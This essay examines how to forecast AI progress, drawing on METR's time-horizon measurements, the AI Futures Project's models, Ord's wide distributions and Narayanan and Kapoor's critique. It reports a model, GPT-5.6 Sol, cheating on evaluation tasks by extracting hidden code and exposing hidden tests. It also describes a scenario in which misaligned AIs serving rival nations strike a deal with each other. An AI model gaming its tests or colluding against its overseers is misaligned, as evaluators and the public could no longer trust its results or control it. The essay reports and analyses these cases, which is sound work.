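If developers take the easiest route, and we can tell which capabilities are easy, we can predict the next ones better than if developers chose at random. People sometimes infer from the path of least resistance that nobody can predict what AI will do next, but it seems to make prediction easier. The *AI 2027* scenario made this kind of prediction by assuming that AI companies would automate coding first and then use it to speed up their research.

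So far that order looks right, but the speed has surprised people who study it professionally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Until METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, one could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

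Outsiders also have trouble seeing which route developers are taking. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions partly by arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a real example of the information problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. The people who know best which routes are easy have commercial and safety reasons to keep that knowledge to themselves.

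Even someone who knew the whole route would not know where its danger thresholds were, though some dangers are easier to guess than others. Finding flaws in software is closely related to writing it, and a computer can check whether a break-in worked, so one would expect AI to become good at hacking early. The hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026 fit that expectation.

Other dangers are only a small change away from a useful capability. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, mentions an AI system built to avoid toxic molecules. Flipping a sign made it generate highly toxic ones instead. A forecaster could have predicted the useful system from the demand for new drugs without seeing how small a change would make it dangerous.

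A developer may not notice a warning point even on a route it expected to take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so this was at most a missed warning.

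The idea that developers take the easiest route therefore supports the case against forecasting less than it first appears to. It does give us a reason to doubt that advances will arrive in a safe order. If nobody chooses the order for safety, we can't assume that methods for controlling AI will arrive before the capabilities that make them necessary.

### Whether the easy route stops short of AGI

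The easiest route may not lead to AGI. TechSpot reports that in the AAAI's survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI's report, criticised the vast investment in scaling. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

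One argument for this view is that reading about the world is a poor way to learn how to act in it. The AAAI report's chapter on robots and other embodied AI argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that an embodied AI can only get this knowledge by interacting with the world. This practice is slow and expensive, but the chapter reports no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied AI that performs at human level.

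The 76% is weaker evidence than it sounds. About two-thirds of the people surveyed were academics, according to The Decoder, and the panel behind the report finished its work in spring 2025, before much of the progress described above. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from a self-selected part of the 475. The wording also matters, because someone can doubt that scaling up current approaches will be enough and still expect companies to find better ones soon. *The Hopium Wars* says the first AGI is highly likely to combine a language model with other components, such as long-term memory, databases and older symbolic methods.

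The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. This is weak evidence, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. A better reply to the sceptics is that AI may help to find whatever is missing. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

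Whether AI can find the missing pieces depends on what they are. Ord distinguishes progress through many small tweaks, which current AI may be able to make, from progress through rare new ideas such as neural networks, which it has not yet shown it can produce. He also notes that calculators took over about half of what mathematicians used to do, and software later took over much of their algebra. Mathematics continued because the job involved more than people had noticed. If AI research is similar, automating the code and the experiments could speed it up for a while, until a lack of new ideas holds it back.

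That would make many AGI forecasts too early, though it would not necessarily delay the dangers that don't depend on AGI.

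## The case that the date can be estimated from measured trends

Forecasters who extrapolate trends don't need to know which ideas AI still lacks. Researchers have kept getting past obstacles, and the past rate of progress already includes the time that took. If the rate has been steady for years, the simplest guess is that it will stay steady for a while longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was growing by about 15 points a year. Naam, who thinks these trends mislead people, reports a rule of thumb that the time horizon at 80% success doubles with every five-point gain. Together these figures imply that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

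Stating a distribution also lets other people check it. In 2025 Eli Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and gave a median of 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, a comparison he could make only because he had written both dates down. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected another year of data would usually narrow the forecasts. But if progress looked slower than expected, the group might become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

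People who refuse to give a date still have to plan, and any plan depends on some assumption about dates. Someone who starts a five-year safety project is betting that there are five years left. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence not arriving in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 ends without superintelligence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers start by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing how fast they can finish each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, its researchers estimate the length.

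An AI then attempts each task several times, and a computer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the AI's passes and failures. An AI with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, for example, would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

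METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but they vary from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

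### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated the trend again:

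| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. Daniel Kokotajlo settled on four months in April, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. Doubling every four months is still an eightfold increase every year.

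The choice of tasks affects the slope of the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old tasks and 131 days with its new ones. The new tasks cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

Software might also be a special case. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks that people pay for.

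The recent pace may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. It attributes the recent burst of progress to developers expanding this cheap kind of training, and they can't keep multiplying its share of the budget. Its author's median estimate was still three years to AGI.

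METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled is evidence to the contrary. According to Naam, though, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

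### Why the measurements give out at about 16 hours

Researchers can measure the length of task at which an AI fails half the time only if they have tasks that it fails, and METR is running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

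Near this ceiling, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on choices that ought to be minor. In March METR (2026) examined the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11 hours 59 minutes. When a researcher altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, extending it to longer tasks. When the researcher instead left out publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them.

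The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

These errors are large in hours, but at a four-month doubling time, the difference between 12 hours and 7 amounts to only about three months of progress.

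The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, was much harder to measure because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In June METR (2026) gave three values for the model's time horizon, depending on how the cheating attempts are treated.

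| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three values robust. The gap between the lowest and highest values equals about 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

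METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible way to judge one model, but forecasters can't count that judgement as new evidence that the trend has continued.

METR has since widened its tests. In September METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in rating conceptual arguments. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

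The models did worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend may therefore be real but describe only part of a researcher's work.

### From a trend to a date

In its first method, the AI Futures Project estimates what time horizon an automated coder would need, and then how much "effective compute" would produce that horizon. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods. The project then simulates when a leading company will have that much, accounting for AI speeding up the research along the way.

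Because the required horizon was so uncertain, the AI Futures Project added a method in August based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess over one, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. In the simplest version of the model, the wait is

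5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which leads to about May 2028. If the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32, the figure in the group's full model, the wait is 25 months.

The present uplift matters more. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a study that METR, which ran it, thought was biased downwards. If that were the true figure, the wait would be about 44 months. The uplift's growth rate is uncertain too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

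Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. I would be a poor check on a sum if I had

 chosen every number in it, and the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods. The group admits that it may have favoured its existing views without meaning to. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered his own figure to 60%.

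Extrapolation also requires a view on whether AI's contribution to research will shorten the doubling time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI does more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's report shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The report is weaker evidence about the second, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. In his view, a twofold speed-up without a chip shortage refutes the most pessimistic economists, but a shortage could still slow progress later. He therefore now considers early automation of AI research much more likely than he did before, and a subsequent intelligence explosion only moderately more likely.

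### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

The forecast behind *AI 2027* used an earlier model, which titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the model's "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

Such a curve has a strange property. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only

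4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months wherever it starts. An AI that starts at 16 hours reaches a horizon of one working year in 21 months. An AI that starts at one second gets there in 36. The second AI starts out nearly 60,000 times worse and arrives 15 months later, so the date comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all from what AI can do today.

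The data up to March 2025 fitted a plain exponential better than a curve of this kind, but there are two arguments for such a curve. Someone who can run a two-year project probably needs few new skills to run a four-year one, so later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones. And if AI will ever manage tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite at some point.

Lifland read a draft of the critique and updated the model before the critique was published. titotal thought the update dealt with some of the objections but not most. Lifland accepted that the model was imperfect but defended it as the "least bad" one. He also argued that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it, as titotal had done. Some of titotal's readers answered that a bad model can be worse than none, and mentioned the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy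 would overtake the American one.

The objection to the superexponential curve seems right, and the AI Futures Project now gives the uplift method the most weight partly because it depends less on the curve's shape. But extrapolation may still be useful, since someone who uses a plain exponential instead still gets dates within a few years.

### What a mistake about the endpoint costs

Suppose the horizon today is 16 hours, the longest that METR considers reliable. The table gives the wait in months for several possible endpoints.

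| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 34 | 60 | 24 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 49 | 86 | 29 |

A career is 480 times as long as a month, but requiring career-length work instead of month-long work adds only about three years at the faster steady rate. Kokotajlo's cut from three years of work to one moves the date by six months at that rate and eleven at the slower one. Under steady exponential growth, a forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the endpoint and still miss the date by only months or a few years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes every wait in the table.

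Forecasters also disagree about which endpoint to use. Kokotajlo reasons that an automated coder doesn't need to handle the longest projects at first, as long as its horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it meets. He compares this to reaching escape velocity. One of his co-forecasters at the AI Futures Project admitted not fully understanding this argument, and thought their biggest difference was a matter of "vibes".

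By the same arithmetic, a large mistake about the starting point moves the forecast date by relatively little. Naam estimates from company data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. He accepts that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the faster rate. His stronger objection is that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than forecast. If that continues, forecasters have the wrong doubling time as well as the wrong starting point.

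All this assumes that the endpoint is a task length, which it may not be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If so, AI will have passed most of the endpoints in the table on that kind of work, but may still be unable to replace a company's engineers.

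A danger threshold may fit the scale even less well. If AI became dangerous by being superhumanly persuasive, the threshold would not correspond to any number of hours of software work. Developers could also have crossed the threshold already. If a horizon of four hours had been enough for some catastrophe, the formula would give a wait of minus eight months, and the trend would have looked normal at the crossing.

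A forecaster who thinks there is, say, a 40% chance that the threshold isn't on this scale can still use the table for the other 60%, but needs a different argument for the 40%.

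## Two other views: very wide estimates, and AGI as the wrong thing to date

Toby Ord gives numerical forecasts, as the trend forecasters do, but his range is much wider. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), his median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape.

### Why Ord's distribution is so wide

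One reason is that well-informed people still disagree. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree see more clearly, although between equals this happens half the time. (Part of this gap may come from definitions, since AI could be able to do remote work for years before employers handed it over.)

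Combining two confident forecasts that disagree can produce a wide distribution. Suppose one forecaster is 80% sure that AI will arrive in 2 to 6 years, and another is 80% sure that it will take 15 to 40. If both forecasts have a long right tail, someone who trusts them equally gets an 80% interval of about 2.5 to 34 years.

Ord's other reason is that most forecasters aren't so confident. Even Kokotajlo, whose median for TED-AI (AI at the level of top human experts) was 2030, gave only a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Ord imagines a policymaker replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that reply undersells the forecast but summarizes it better than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

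This second reason has weakened since Ord wrote. After METR's report in November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of such an AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so the more confident of them now place most of their probability within a period of little more than a year. Ord could fairly answer that Kokotajlo's dates moved later after 2023 and then earlier again, which is a reason to distrust any narrow range of dates from him.

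### A goal that recedes

Ord also doubts that anyone can tell how much is left to do. AI has repeatedly gone from failing a benchmark to saturating it, which means scoring too high for the benchmark to distinguish between good systems. A perfect score doesn't show whether there is one more layer of ability to master or ten, though each time people are tempted to think that this benchmark was the last one.

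Steve Newman tried to explain this in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), arguing that people discover what some problems involve only as they solve them. Self-driving cars had covered millions of miles without a driver, yet sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007 they still weren't ready for general use. Until a car can stay in its lane, its makers can't learn how it handles windblown rubbish, and until it can handle rubbish, it won't drive far enough to encounter many fire engines. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them.

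Newman thought AGI was the same kind of problem. Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, so changing the criteria for AGI afterwards was an honest response to what people had learned. He concluded that the goal moves away almost as fast as AI approaches it.

If that were still true, forecasters would always think AGI about equally far off, but they have moved their dates closer. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT "long timelines" meant there was no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, whereas many sceptics now say 10 or 20. In 2023, Newman pointed out that AI's successes were all on tasks a person could do in a few minutes without revising anything. AI has since passed that limit, with METR measuring horizons of many hours on software tasks. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, so another layer has come into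 view.

People have sometimes made the goal easier to reach, too. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Most of today's definitions of AGI require only cognitive work, so a system could meet them without doing physical tasks such as greasing a car.

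### Whether this is still a forecast

Ord's interval ends a century from now, so one could object that he has stopped forecasting without admitting it. He partly agrees, since he sums up his view on when AGI will arrive by saying that we don't know.

Ord's distribution is more informative than its width suggests. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. Together with his median and interval, this figure implies the following chances.

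| Years from 2026 | Chance of arrival in the period | Average yearly chance, if it hasn't arrived already |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 6 to 12 | 30% | 6.5% |
| 13 to 100 | 40% | 1.8% |

Ord's yearly chance rises into the 2030s and then falls by more than two-thirds, a pattern that someone with no information would have no reason to choose. One reason for the fall is that computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies spent more and moved existing chip production over to AI, which they can't keep doing. Ord also thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, building it may take new ideas.

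His forecast can also score worse than a narrower one. Suppose a rival gives a 90% chance of arrival within five years, where Ord gives 20%. If transformative AI does arrive by then, the rival will have given that outcome 4.5 times as much probability as Ord did. If it doesn't, Ord will have given that outcome eight times as much as the rival. So Ord offers a real distribution, and it is useful for some decisions. A 20% chance within five years is enough to justify preparing for early arrival, which is one of the things he wants governments to do. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether the next model is safe to train.

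The remaining objection is that there is no well-defined event to forecast. Ord answers it with his analogy of hikers who can't say when they entered a cloud. The cloud stands for AGI, and the clear air above it stands for superintelligence, which everyone will eventually agree has been reached. He thinks the air is already a bit misty. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that current AI should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but considers the question debatable.

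The cloud image works for AGI as a broad stage of development but less well for danger. The hazard in the image is the cloud itself, which thickens gradually. A danger threshold may be more like a cliff edge inside the cloud, and hikers roped together would still want to know where that edge was.

Ord's essay also describes the event he forecasts in two different ways. At first, any one of his examples of civilisational change is enough, such as AI that could take over if it were misaligned. But his numbers are for AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If AI could take over before it had sped up science that much, the danger would come before the event he forecasts. Even his very wide distribution may therefore put too little probability on an early danger threshold.

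### AGI without a date that matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that knowing when AGI will arrive would tell us little. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be unmistakable or to change the world at once.

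They expect no immediate effect because a technology has to spread before it can transform an economy. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods, the innovation that turns them into products, and the diffusion of those products through society. Companies then have to train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread in this way. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long.

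They also have evidence from AI. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as which offenders will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complicated models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also cite a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

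Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they said they found it strange that interest in their view surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. Their argument is about how people adopt AI, so one model's strength or weakness doesn't prove or refute it.

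The claim that nobody will recognise AGI when it arrives comes from a problem with definitions. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this definition describes the world as much as the AI. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people. Other definitions require AI to really understand causes or be able to reason, which is very hard to observe. Benchmark scores are easy to observe, but developers can train AI to score well without making it useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only after seeing what it did to the world.

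In discussing danger, they similarly distinguish capability, which is what an AI can do when given a task, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They hold that people decide how much power to give an AI, so no level of capability by itself takes control away from humanity. This seems right about a cautious operator, but it depends on every developer being cautious. They expect business incentives and regulation to ensure that developers are.

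They allow for one exception. AI might be able to improve itself without limit, and its effects could then arrive suddenly even if most of the economy adopted it slowly. They consider this doubtful but want early warning systems for it. They add that AGI is the wrong warning sign, because AI could reach AGI while still far from recursive self-improvement, or the other way round.

### Their case against the probabilities

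Narayanan and Kapoor have a more fundamental objection to forecasting the danger itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

An insurer can point to past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

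| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| People with strong forecasting records | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A good record on other questions wouldn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher under a common scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but nobody will collect that many either.

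This argument is much stronger against estimates of extinction than against dates for AGI. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance in five years isn't estimating a tiny probability, and can also make shorter-range predictions for other people to check. But part of the argument does apply to Ord's mixture of expert opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that averaging many forecasts won't help if the forecasters share a bias, and people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. Ord's mixture allows for mistakes that only some experts make, but it offers little protection against one they all make.

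### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, though the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but doctors and legal professionals have mostly started using AI without waiting for their institutions. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

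Such surveys show how many people use AI, but not how much it changes their work. Narayanan and Kapoor use their figure for working hours to make this point. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

It also doubts that companies will be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Shortly before the reply, an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner briefly took it down, then redeployed it.

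The more important disagreement is about where AI has to spread. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they can speed up AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that research to be automated gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep.

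METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed fits the AI Futures Project's account of where adoption comes first, but the wider economy still fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US unemployment was below 5%, growth was about average, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. If research can speed up this much while the economy barely changes, economic statistics give little warning of what AI companies are about to build.

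The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that AI risk is uniquely hard to estimate. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, but nobody thinks governments should ignore nuclear war because of that spread. In early March 2020, some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. Comparing AI to a pandemic is slightly unfair, since epidemiologists had seen pandemics before, but it shows that lacking a reliable probability is no reason to act as if the probability were zero.

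### Harm that needs no diffusion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an employer to reorganise. They base their prediction about jobs on slow diffusion, but their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders and how well society can withstand attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort from cybersecurity, where automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited because they had them too and had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they think AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. For biological weapons, they note that an attacker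 would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments could make each of these harder to get.

So misuse can have a danger threshold even if AGI is not a milestone, and where that threshold lies depends on the defences as well as the AI. For example, an AI that can do little against a well-maintained network might cripple a neglected one.

This also makes dates useful again. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best. If they are right, defenders who wait until a developer builds a dangerous model have only those months to prepare. A forecast of the dangerous capability could give them longer, even without a forecast of AGI. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports a similar view from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who doubts AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so jagged,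 but thinks AI may already have dangerous capabilities.

Misaligned AI is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Weighing attack against defence assumes that the defender's AI is on the defender's side. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection, and the two AIs make a deal with each other instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people need not give AI that much power. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, where the AI Futures Project thinks an arms race matters most. Slow adoption of AI in hospitals is very weak evidence of what an army would do if it thought its enemy was ahead.

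## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check, because most are for dates only a few years ahead. People can also start grading a scenario before it ends, because it contains dozens of smaller claims. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have almost no usable track record, and this would be true even if the forecasters had been better.

### Benchmark scores

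In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to forecast AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. They did so again the next year, after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts did worse than forecasters, but the two accounts agree that both groups underestimated progress.

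The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, also asked short-range questions. Its 169 participants went through four stages, which, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and these are the probabilities that participants gave to what happened:

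| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500. These products exaggerate how badly both groups did, because multiplying treats the four results as independent, and one unexpected burst of progress in language models could explain them all.

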